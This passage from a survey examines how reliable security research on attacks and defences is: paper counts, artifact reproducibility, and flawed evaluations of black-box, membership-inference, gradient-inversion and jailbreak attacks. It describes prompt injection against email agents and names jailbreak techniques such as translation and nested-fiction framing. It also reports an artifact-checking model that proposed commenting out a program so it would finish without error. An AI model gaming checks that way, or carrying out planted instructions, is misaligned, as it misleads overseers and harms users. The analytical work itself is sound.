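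| Kim and colleagues | Methods for attacking or defending agents | 51 | 60 | 0.85 |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Individual attacks and safeguards | 284 | 452 | 0.63 |

These ratios range from three attacks per defence to fewer than two attacks for every three defences. Some of this variation reflects real differences between topics, as jailbreaks do seem to attract more attack research. But the ratio also changed within a single review when Mia and colleagues removed duplicates and out-of-scope work, which cut the list of attacks to 43% of its initial length and the list of defences to 72%. Much of the initial lead for attacks therefore came from entries that were duplicates or out of scope.

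In the robot review, whether attacks or defences are more numerous depends on what counts as a defence. Attacks outnumber defences among the core studies, but Liu and colleagues also include 22 defence records and only 3 attack records from neighbouring areas. Their defences include systems that detect when a robot has failed at a task or that stop it from hitting something. These are useful even when nobody is attacking the robot, so a stricter reviewer might not count them as security research.

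The database behind a count can also skew it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on 932 papers from a language-model security database that deliberately focuses on attacks and vulnerabilities. Anyone who used this database to compare the number of attack and defence papers would presumably find far more on attacks, but would learn very little from the difference.

Near-equal totals can hide gaps in what the defences cover. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work on agents addresses injection attacks. Researchers have given the least attention to malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another and to attacks on an agent's reasoning before it uses any tool. For robots, Liu and colleagues list 46 defence records and 29 attack records that involve the step where the model's decisions become actions,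 but only two defence and six attack records for networks and supporting software. They suggest that researchers who can't fully trust the model prefer to add a check just before it acts. Such a check may stop a dangerous movement but miss a false memory that affects what the robot does later.

### Is the imbalance a problem?

Even a precise ratio of attack to defence papers wouldn't show whether the field does too little defence research. Zhang does not claim that the two kinds of paper should be equal in number, and there is no obvious reason they should be. One defence, such as software that withholds the sending tool from an agent that only needs to read mail, can stop many published attacks, while other attacks may take several defences to stop. Liu and colleagues add that paper counts measure researchers' attention rather than danger, and that some topics attract papers partly because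 experiments on them are easy to quantify.

Zhang accepts that researchers in new areas should map threats first, because premature defences may be weak or aimed at the wrong danger. Attack research also helps defenders. Certified robustness researchers need earlier attacks to define what their guarantees should cover, and one of the SoKs showed that some attacks that reconstruct private training data from shared model updates were weaker than earlier papers had suggested. But Zhang rejects the argument for older threats such as adversarial examples, and adds that the gap between attack and defence papers should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened.

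The reply about older threats is persuasive, because defenders would probably learn less from one more attack on a well-understood weakness than from a good mitigation. The argument from the widening gap is weaker, since growth alone could have widened the gap.

The robot studies are a useful test because that field is very young. If researchers normally mapped threats first, attack papers should have led at the start. Instead, Liu and colleagues list 38 defence records and 28 attack records up to the end of 2025, then 23 and 30 for 2026 up to mid-August, so attacks caught up with defences. The defence records from neighbouring areas may explain some of the early lead, so this is only one imperfect counterexample. But it is some evidence against Zhang's view as well as the objectors', because an easier route to publication should also have given attack papers a head start.

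Another objection is that the real shortage is in deployment. Organisations may leave a good defence unused because it slows their system, costs too much or requires new hardware, and publishing more defences would not change that. One of the SoKs found no industry defences against several kinds of model theft. Zhang takes this as a sign of how little companies disclose, not as proof that they have no defences. If Zhang is right, paper counts understate how much defensive work people do.

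Zhang concedes that deployment may be the main obstacle in some areas and broadens the proposal to include engineering work, benchmark maintenance, secure hardware and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang still wants more public defence research, because outsiders can't examine or build on a defence that exists only inside a company, but leaves open which incentives would bring it about.

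For agents, the point about deployment is stronger than the one about a young field. Kim and colleagues' review includes 60 defence methods, so the developer of an email agent probably has enough proposals to choose from. But the developer needs to know which ones work before deploying any of them, and a published paper may not contain enough evidence to tell. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about the defence, and that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images. More papers like these would bring the number of defence papers closer to the number of attack papers, but they wouldn't give developers much more reason to trust a defence.

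## What reproduction studies and artifact evaluation show

Before relying on a published defence, a developer could check whether other people get the same results from the paper's code and data. Researchers call this reproduction, whereas replication means testing the paper's claim again with new data or methods. Outsiders have been able to reproduce only a small share of security papers, usually because the code is missing or doesn't run. But reproduction studies have not compared attack papers with defence papers, and a defence with reproducible results may still fail against a new attack.

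### What the badges certify

Many security conferences now have a committee that checks a paper's artifact (its code, data and instructions) and awards badges if it passes. For its 2026 security conference, one of the four leading ones in the field, USENIX required authors to link to their artifact when they submitted the paper, or explain why they couldn't share it. In the first of two rounds, USENIX told authors on 4 December 2025 whether it had conditionally accepted their papers. Most of those accepted then had a week to put the artifact in a permanent archive. The committee checked that everything they had promised was there, and papers that failed this check lost their place at the conference.

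Final papers were due on 15 January 2026. The committee checked whether artifacts worked only after that date, and only if the authors asked. At least two members reviewed each artifact and could ask the authors to fix problems, and the committee announced its decisions in March. The papers were therefore accepted and final before the committee reran any experiments.

The sysartifacts *Badges* page defines three badges using the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The table's example is an invented paper on an email filter that stopped 297 of 300 planted messages, so attack success was 1%.

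| Badge | What the committee confirms | In the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in a public archive | Anyone can download the filter and the 300 messages |
| Functional | The artifact is documented, complete, consistent with the paper and usable | The filter runs and sorts messages |
| Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, at least partly with the authors' artifact | The filter again stops 297 of the 300 messages |

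ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so a "replicated" badge awarded under the old definitions means what "reproduced" means now.

### Rerunning ten years of papers

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to rerun a decade of research. They collected 744 papers in which researchers had trained a machine-learning model, all published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Some are about attacks on such models, but others are about using machine learning for different security tasks, such as guessing passwords.

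They found code for 298 of the papers. For each one, they followed the authors' instructions and spent up to an hour on setup and debugging. If the code didn't run by then, they counted it as not working. They allowed ten hours for training a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the number reported in the paper. Where their attempts differed, they used the most favourable outcome. The project took more than eight person-years.

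Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run. Across the four conferences, 59 artifacts reproduced the paper's results, which is a fifth of the artifacts and about 8% of all the papers. Another 11 ran but gave different results. The other artifacts that ran gave no result that the researchers could compare with the paper. Often this was because files or settings were missing, and in one case the code for a paper that claimed a faster system only printed "DONE!".

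The study is mainly evidence of missing and broken software, not evidence that 92% of the papers are wrong. Most had no code to test, and when an artifact produced a comparable result, it matched the paper in 59 of 70 cases (84%). That rate may not apply to the other papers, because researchers who release tidy code may also run more careful experiments. An hour is also a short time to spend on someone else's code, and teams that badly needed the artifacts might get more of them to work.

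The 5% tolerance makes sense for a model that is right 90% of the time, but less sense for a defence with an attack success rate of 1%. If the tolerance is relative to the claimed figure, one extra successful attack among the filter's 300 messages would count as a failed reproduction. If it means five percentage points, an attack success rate of 6% would count as a match, even though six times as many attacks got through.

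In a follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 2,009 papers on all security topics from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. They found artifacts for 579 of the papers and got 35% of these to run, again with about an hour of debugging. Many artifacts are only tools or demonstrations, so they also checked whether each one was designed to reproduce its paper's results. Only 78 of the 2,009 papers (3.9%) had an artifact that was designed for this and ran. When comparing an artifact's results with the paper's, they allowed a difference of 10%, twice the earlier tolerance.

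The 3.9% is an average over a period of rapid change. In 2013, 3.3% of the papers came with code, and 0.8% came with code that the researchers could run. By 2023 these figures had risen to 50.2% and 21.0%. Recent papers are therefore much more likely than average to have code that runs, but most still don't.

Research on fuzzing shows that running a paper's code is only the start of checking its claims. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to find bugs, which helps both attackers and the people who fix them. In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) identified 289 fuzzing papers and found that 74% had released code, though only 23% had a badge. They then tried to reproduce some claims from eight papers and could not fully support them.

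Eight papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a close reading of 150 papers revealed problems that rerunning the code might not expose. Fuzzing is partly random, so researchers need to repeat each test. An influential guide had used 30 repetitions, but researchers interpreted its advice as anywhere from three to 20. In 17% of the papers, researchers tested their tools on artificial bugs that fuzzers find easily and that don't resemble real ones. A tool could do well on these bugs and still miss real ones, much as a filter can do well on a static attack set and miss an adaptive attack.

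### Whether committees help

USENIX Security set up its artifact evaluation committee in 2020, the first of the four leading conferences to do so. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues tested whether papers at the four conferences were more likely to have code from that year on. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the two periods to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one. This happened in 6.8% of shuffles (p = 0.068), so they found no statistically significant difference.

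This is weak evidence that committees don't help, because the test was unlikely to detect an effect. It covered all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had a committee during those years. It may also have had too few data points to produce a significant result. If the researchers shuffled ten yearly figures, as their description suggests, there are only 120 ways to choose which three years count as "after", so p could not have been lower than about 0.008, which is above the 0.005 threshold they had set for significance.

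The test also measured whether code was available, not whether it worked. At USENIX Security, the artifacts that authors submitted to the committee seemed to work more often than the others, but there were too few to test this statistically.

The 2025 study allows a better comparison, because two of its conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, both set up evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that weren't evaluated. At WiSec, they were between 18 points less likely and 27 points more likely to run, so evaluation may have made no difference. Overall, 40% of ACSAC's artifacts ran, but only 20% of WiSec's. At the two comparison conferences, which had no committees, 29% and 36% of artifacts ran.

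Olszewski and colleagues think the evaluation procedure matters. At ACSAC, evaluators and authors spend a month going back and forth to fix problems, whereas WiSec's authors submit their artifact once and get a verdict. Their explanation is plausible, but there are others. WiSec covers wireless and mobile security, where an experiment may need radios or phones that outsiders don't have. Authors also choose whether to submit an artifact, and those with working code have more reason to do so.

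Making participation compulsory seems to have a larger effect. According to ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, which covers 2,170 evaluated security artifacts, USENIX Security's 2025 open-science policy more than doubled participation in a year. However, for *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 9,000 papers published since 2000 and found that policy changes did not consistently coincide with more sharing. Both findings could be right, because a conference that requires evaluation will also evaluate artifacts that authors would have shared anyway.

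### What happens to badged code

A "reproduced" badge only shows that the code worked when the committee tried it. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to use 97 artifacts with this badge, from 2020 and a more recent year. They generally spent no more than an hour on each and did not contact the authors.

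About 12% of the artifacts were impossible to find or lacked essential parts, which left 85. Of these, 23 needed hardware or software that is not widely available. The researchers got 43 of the remaining 62 to run but considered only 23 easy to reuse, meaning less than ten minutes of active work (Ballon, 2026, *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*). Three had stopped working within four months of their evaluation. Software changes quickly, and nobody has much reason to keep old research code up to date.

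Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in a position paper, *Living Artifacts*, that badges have improved the availability and quality of artifacts but have not yet led more researchers to reuse them. They propose letting other researchers update an artifact while the original version stays in an archive. A developer would find an updated filter more useful than a broken one, but the original test results might no longer apply, so somebody would have to test it again.

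The committees also don't check whether the code is safe to use. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran automatic security scanners on 1,388 artifacts from the four leading conferences and got more than 132,000 warnings. They examined 250 by hand, five for each of the 50 most widespread types. They found that 138 were false alarms, 102 flagged poor practices that seemed harmless as the artifact used them, and ten flagged a plausible danger to anyone reusing the code. One tool, for example, inserted a user-supplied address into a system command, so anyone who put the tool online might let strangers run commands on their machine.

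These ten cases can't show how common dangerous artifacts are, because the researchers chose the most widespread types of warning instead of a random sample. But a developer who copies a filter from a badged artifact should still check the code, since a security badge is easy to mistake for a sign that the code is secure.

Checking artifacts takes a lot of work, so some researchers want language models to help. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a paper, judges whether its code is likely to run, and then tries to install and run it. They tested it on 126 papers from the 2023 reproduction study and report an accuracy of 72%. But the code for 93 of those papers, or 74%, did not run in that study, so a system that always answered "doesn't run" would have been slightly more accurate. Their system classified 20 artifacts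 as working, including nine of the 33 that did work.

In one trial, the model suggested turning the whole program into comments, which a computer ignores. The program would have finished without an error because it did nothing. A committee that used such a system would have to check that the system had run the real experiment.

Heye and colleagues used small models that are far behind today's best. Rani and Rossow gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, tools for exploring an artifact's code. Its judgement of whether a warning was relevant to security matched theirs in 94% of the 250 cases. This is a different task, but the high agreement suggests that the results for installing and running artifacts may already be out of date.

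### Attack papers and defence papers

None of these figures shows whether attack papers or defence papers are easier to reproduce. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues recorded details of each paper's model, training, data and code, but they don't list whether it presented an attack or a defence. Their 2025 study compares topics, programming languages and funders. It found that 38% of hardware security artifacts ran, compared with 21% of cryptography artifacts, but researchers publish both attacks and defences in each field. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues also found large differences between subfields in how often researchers share artifacts, but these differences don't separate attacks from defences either. The reproduction studies therefore can't show whether the evidence is skewed toward attacks.

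Another team could compare how often attack and defence artifacts run without repeating eight person-years of work. Olszewski and colleagues have published a spreadsheet with the outcome for each of the 744 papers, so the team would only have to label each paper as an attack, a defence or neither. The comparison would still be rough, because if the 298 artifacts were split evenly between attacks and defences, the shares that ran would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

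A difference would also be hard to interpret. USENIX lets authors withhold an artifact for ethical reasons, and gives attacks on unfixed flaws as an example. Attack code can also stop working because a company read the paper and fixed the flaw. Attack papers could therefore have a lower reproduction rate even if their claims were more often true.

### Reproducible results from a flawed test

A reproducible result can still be misleading. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the four leading conferences for ten common mistakes. Most of the papers were about detecting or analysing threats such as malware, though four covered attacks that work out which websites people visit. Every paper made at least three of the mistakes, at least in part. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the problem,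 and 73% used information that a real system would not have had. More than half did not properly consider attackers who target the machine learning itself.

The researchers did not choose the 30 papers at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But when they surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the mistakes.

One of their experiments shows how reproducing a result can fail to expose such a mistake. They trained two malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. One detector caught 96% of the malware and the other 88%. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, these figures fell to 85% and 73%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so the software had partly learned to recognise where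 apps came from. Anyone who reran the original test with the same data would get the higher figures.

An injection filter could fail in the same way. If all the planted messages in its training data use similar wording and all the harmless ones come from one company's archive, the filter may learn to recognise the wording or the company. It would then do well whenever somebody repeated the test, but miss an injection that looked like ordinary company email.

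Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. A filter that stops 99% of planted messages and only 1% of harmless ones may still be impractical. If there are a hundred harmless messages for every planted one, it will block slightly more harmless messages than planted ones, and users would probably switch it off. A committee could confirm both percentages without noticing this problem.

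### What a reproduced 1% leaves open

In the invented paper, the committee confirmed that the filter stopped 297 of 300 messages, but it did not choose those messages. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* ask authors to list their paper's main claims and explain how to reproduce each one, and the committee works from that list. If the authors never tried an adaptive attack, the committee doesn't have to either. The "reproduced" badge is therefore good evidence that the authors reported their test correctly, but it is no evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who adapts.

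*The Reproducibility Revolution*, an article from FICS, a security institute at the University of Florida, describes a framework that divides an experiment into its setting, method, data and analysis. A later researcher can keep or change each one, and only one of the 16 combinations, exact reproduction, keeps all four the same. A researcher who tries the filter on a new list of stock messages changes the data. One who lets an attacker adapt to the filter also changes the method, and one who moves the filter to another agent changes the setting. The filter could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

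A good defence can also have an artifact that doesn't work. Suppose the software that withholds the sending tool from an email agent depends on a discontinued library, and nobody can run it any more. It would count as a failure in a reproduction study, but the design would still be sound, and a developer who rebuilt the software could prevent the agent from forwarding the contract.

Working code is still valuable for testing a defence, because testers can attack it directly. Carlini could break the digit-recognition defence by changing one line because he had the authors' code. Without it, a tester has to rebuild the defence from the paper, and the authors can blame any successful attack on mistakes in the rebuilt version. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers assume an adaptive attacker and treat this kind of testing as required in security research. A committee could ask for evidence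 of such a test before giving a defence a badge, but it would then be judging the quality of the research, which artifact committees generally leave to the paper's reviewers.

### Models that change or disappear

Agents add a further difficulty because many run on models that researchers can't save. If a model's developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), researchers can store a copy with their code. But a hosted model runs on a company's computers, and researchers can only send it text and receive its replies. The company can update or withdraw the model, or add a filter, so years later the researchers' archived code may call a model that no longer exists.

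Other research that relies on the internet has the same problem. FICS reports that 14.9% of the original web addresses in an award-winning study of websites that break privacy rules on cookies no longer worked when researchers tried to reproduce it. Changes to a hosted model can be harder to notice than a missing website, because the model may keep its name and still answer every request after the company has changed how it behaves.

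Such changes can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose that in the original test, attacks succeeded in 40% of inboxes without the filter and 10% with it. A year later, another team tests only the filtered agent, and attacks succeed in 4% of inboxes. The filter may be working better, or the company may have trained the model to ignore planted messages, in which case the filter might now add almost nothing. The team can only tell by also running the agent without the filter at about the same time.

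If an attack that uses a planted message no longer works, the original researchers may have made a mistake, or the company may have fixed the weakness. Full records of the original runs help because they show that the agent did forward the contract on a certain date. These records are less useful for a defence, because other people can use them to check the authors' counts but can't try a new attack on a saved conversation.

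Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version and the dates of their tests, and by repeating the main experiment on a model with published weights. Other people can then rerun at least that experiment and attack the defence themselves. However, the results may not carry over to the hosted model, which might resist different attacks or be better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

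## How reliable published attack results are

An attack result, like a defence result, can be reproducible and still misleading. Researchers have closely audited three areas of attack research, and in each they found tests that favoured the new attack by comparing it with weak rivals, using flawed data or setting convenient conditions. They also found some tests that made attacks look weaker than they are. The researchers did not choose these areas at random, so the audits can't show what share of all attack papers is unreliable.

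### Black-box attacks on image classifiers

Black-box attacks on image classifiers alter an image until the model mislabels it. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) surveys 164 such attacks and sorts them by whether the attacker can query the model, how much each reply reveals, and what data the attacker already has. Some papers compared a new attack with an older one designed for an attacker with fewer resources.

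One new attack, ODS-RGF, used four surrogate models, which are stand-ins that the attacker can inspect. Its inventors compared it with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They used the surrogates to prepare altered images, and ran the Square Attack only on the images that didn't fool the real target. This took 117 queries on average, less than a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed. ODS-RGF is therefore less impressive than it first appeared, and the threat is more serious, because an attacker with surrogates needs far fewer queries than the original paper suggested.

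Researchers also tend to stop every attack after the same number of steps, often 40 when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, but real attackers have no reason to stop there. When Suya and colleagues let one attack run for more steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than another attack needed for 40 steps. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off and comparing them by computing time.

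Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against an ordinary model if the attacker is allowed to alter the image enough. When the researchers halved the permitted alteration, the success rates of some attacks fell below 60%. Against a model trained to resist attacks, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

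### Guessing what was in the training data

In an ideal test of a membership inference attack, researchers would randomly choose which texts go into a model's training data, then check whether the attack can identify them. Training a large language model for this is too expensive, so researchers have usually tested attacks on models already released, comparing older texts that were probably in the training data with texts published after the data was collected.

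But old and new texts also differ in other ways. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple classifier that counts words and never queries the language model. The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

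| Test data | Published attack | Word counter without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles about events | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 0.86 | at least 0.97 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On Wikipedia, the word counter relied mostly on years such as 2014 and 2023. Meeus had helped create the Gutenberg and academic datasets for an earlier attack, and had matched the books by their original year of publication. But the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its ebooks had changed over time, and the word counter detected the change. Researchers tested at least ten later attacks on these datasets or similar ones.

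For a fairer test, Meeus and colleagues used a public dataset that its creators had randomly split into training texts and held-back texts. Other researchers had already removed held-back texts that overlapped heavily with the training texts. Eleven attack methods scored between 0.47 and 0.54, little or no better than guessing. Five were recent methods whose inventors had reported improvements over older ones.

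This doesn't prove that models keep their training data private. Even the held-back texts can contain passages that the model has seen elsewhere, which makes the task harder. In another test, researchers planted unique passages in a model's training data. The best attack scored 0.70 on passages that appeared 1,000 times, but most attacks were close to guessing on those that appeared ten times. The attacks can detect some heavily repeated text, so the threat is much narrower than it seemed from the original scores.

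The flawed datasets also affect research on defences, where researchers have used them to test whether a model has "unlearned" a text. If the attack actually detects the text's age, its score may stay high even after the model has completely forgotten the text. Newer attacks, such as *AttenMIA* (2026), which uses signals from inside the model, need the same check with a word counter before anyone relies on their stronger results.

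### Reconstructing images from training updates

Zhang's example of convenient test conditions was gradient inversion, a reconstruction attack on federated learning. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model by sending a central server only the changes to the model from training on their own data. In the attack, the server starts with a random image, calculates the change it would have caused, and adjusts the image until the calculated change matches the one the participant sent.

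The convenient condition is a batch size of 1, meaning that each update is computed from one image. Zhang took this example from a review by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Larger batches mix several images into each update, and participants normally train on many batches before they send anything. A participant who goes through *N* images *E* times in batches of *B* makes *EN*/*B* updates. With 5,000 images, batches of 50 and one pass, that is 100 updates. The server receives only their total, although each update after the first started from a slightly different model.

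Many attack papers assume a single update. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested attacks after several. They scored each reconstruction by how different it looked from the original, where 0 meant identical and anything above 0.1 counted as unrecognisable. For one attack on batches of four small images, the score was 0.02 after one update, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. A second attack, which used an image generator, failed somewhere between two and four updates.

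Even with a single update, the attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. On larger images, they could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed. Du and colleagues also found that some attacks depend on information that participants don't have to share, such as their training settings. They conclude that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

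That conclusion may be too broad. They tested servers that follow the rules, but a malicious server can alter the model so that the updates reveal more. Du and colleagues think participants would notice, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a method for detecting such changes. But *Learning to Invert* (2022) describes an attack that can adapt to several kinds of defence, and *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets realistic settings. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks have also expanded to large batches, several rounds of training and language models. The audit is good evidence that the attacks it tested are weaker in practice than they looked, but later attacks need to be tested separately.

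Unlike attackers, researchers can compare a reconstruction with the original. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing attacks give the attacker no built-in way to tell whether a reconstruction is right. A person may be able to judge whether a picture looks plausible, but judging a row of numbers from a medical table is much harder. The paper proposes an attack that would remove this limitation by verifying its own results.

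### Graders that count useless answers

It is also hard to decide what counts as a successful attack on a language model. Researchers usually score jailbreaks with a grader, which is software that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that many graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

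StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, was designed to measure whether an answer would help someone who made a forbidden request. The grader gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, and the score is (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. An answer with ratings of 3 and 4 would score 0.625.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders on eight attacks, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. The first grader looked only for refusal phrases, and the second was a trained classifier. The third was a language model, Qwen3, which followed StrongREJECT's instructions and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

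| Method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Framing the request as nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording the request to be persuasive | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to two of the graders and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translation attack's final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker. The fiction attack had the opposite problem with the classifier, which counted no successes where Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150. The researchers did not check Qwen3 against independent human labels,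 so its figures aren't necessarily correct.

A grader's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds in 50 of 1,000 cases (5%), and the grader catches all 50 but also counts 10% of the 950 failures as successes. It will report 145 successes (14.5%), and 95 of them, almost two thirds, will be false.

The general formula, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, is

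reported rate = *T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In the example, *T* is 1 and *F* is 0.1. A tester who knows both can work backwards to the true rate: (14.5% − 10%)/90% = 5%.

The same grader would make a good defence look less effective than it is. If a filter cut the true success rate from 40% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 46% to 14.5%. The filter would have stopped seven eighths of the successful attacks, but would appear to have stopped about two thirds.

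Using the same grader for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, while the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. Testers therefore need to report both error rates for each system and each kind of attack, not just overall accuracy.

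Attacks can also fool the grader into missing a real success. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the same grader as the test and blocks every answer that the grader would call harmful. The defence would get a perfect score even if it let through harmful answers that the grader failed to recognise.

### Many attempts reported as one rate

Attack success rates often don't show how many attempts the attacker had. Huang and Gupta, who led a 2021 audit of gradient inversion, later co-wrote a jailbreak paper with this problem. It reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the new method had 392 chances per request, from eight answers under each of 49 settings, while the rival had one. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the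 time.

Repeating a plain request can therefore look as effective as a sophisticated attack. An earlier study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts but plain requests only one. The plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2, a model from 2023. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated them 50 times with the model's randomness turned up, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but researchers who propose a new attack should at least show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

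Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. With a 10% false-positive rate and independent errors, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success 65% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The refusal-phrase grader counted every request as a success, Qwen3 counted only half, and an informal check by hand suggested about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent.

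Even 42% is worrying, because none of the plain requests succeeded when the model answered only once. Correcting for repeated attempts lowers the success rate attributable to jailbreaks, but it also shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The number and arrangement of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fiction attack by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers and gave the rewriting attack one line of search instead of five, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%.

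Success rates are also hard to compare when the attackers have different goals. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to break companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could reasonably answer. In the political category, the attacks succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A model that helpfully answered the acceptable ones would get a worse safety score.

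Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must be estimates of comparable things, which rules out comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for 392 attempts, and the test must measure those things accurately. An 80% rate from one jailbreak paper and a 40% rate from another usually meet neither condition, so they don't show that the first attack is twice as effective or that the first model is half as safe.

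### Possible and likely

An attack on one system under favourable conditions can still be an important warning. Recovering a single image at batch size 1 showed that keeping data with its owner, which people had hoped would make federated learning private, isn't sufficient protection by itself. Attacks can also improve. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), early methods deteriorated at batch sizes above 8, but a later one reached 48.

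Rando and colleagues argue that demonstrating an attack is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that only aim to find examples of bad behaviour, because their criticism is about comparing rates. These are good reasons to publish an attack that works only in a laboratory, but not to present it as a common danger.

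One verified success shows that an attack is possible. To show that it is likely to work in real use, researchers also need to test it in ordinary settings, with the access and information that a real attacker would have. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) did part of this in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* and found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. Whether anyone will use an attack also depends on its cost and the attacker's alternatives. Suya and colleagues cite research suggesting that real attackers prefer cheap methods that are easy to automate, so a sophisticated attack may be rare even if it works.

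If a planted message makes an email agent forward a contract in one verified run, the developer has enough reason to ask whether the agent should be able to forward files without the user's approval. To estimate how many users will have a contract leaked, the developer would also need to know how often the attack works under the agent's normal settings, how many attempts a stranger gets, and how often strangers try.

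## What happens when published defences are attacked again

Researchers were re-testing defences for image classifiers years before there were email agents to protect. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker usually finds these images by following the gradient, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Some defences had only made the gradient useless, so the standard attack failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested newer defences in 2020. Nasr and colleagues cite both studies as part of a pattern in which variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences. Training the model on attacks optimised against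 it as it learns has held up better, but this protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

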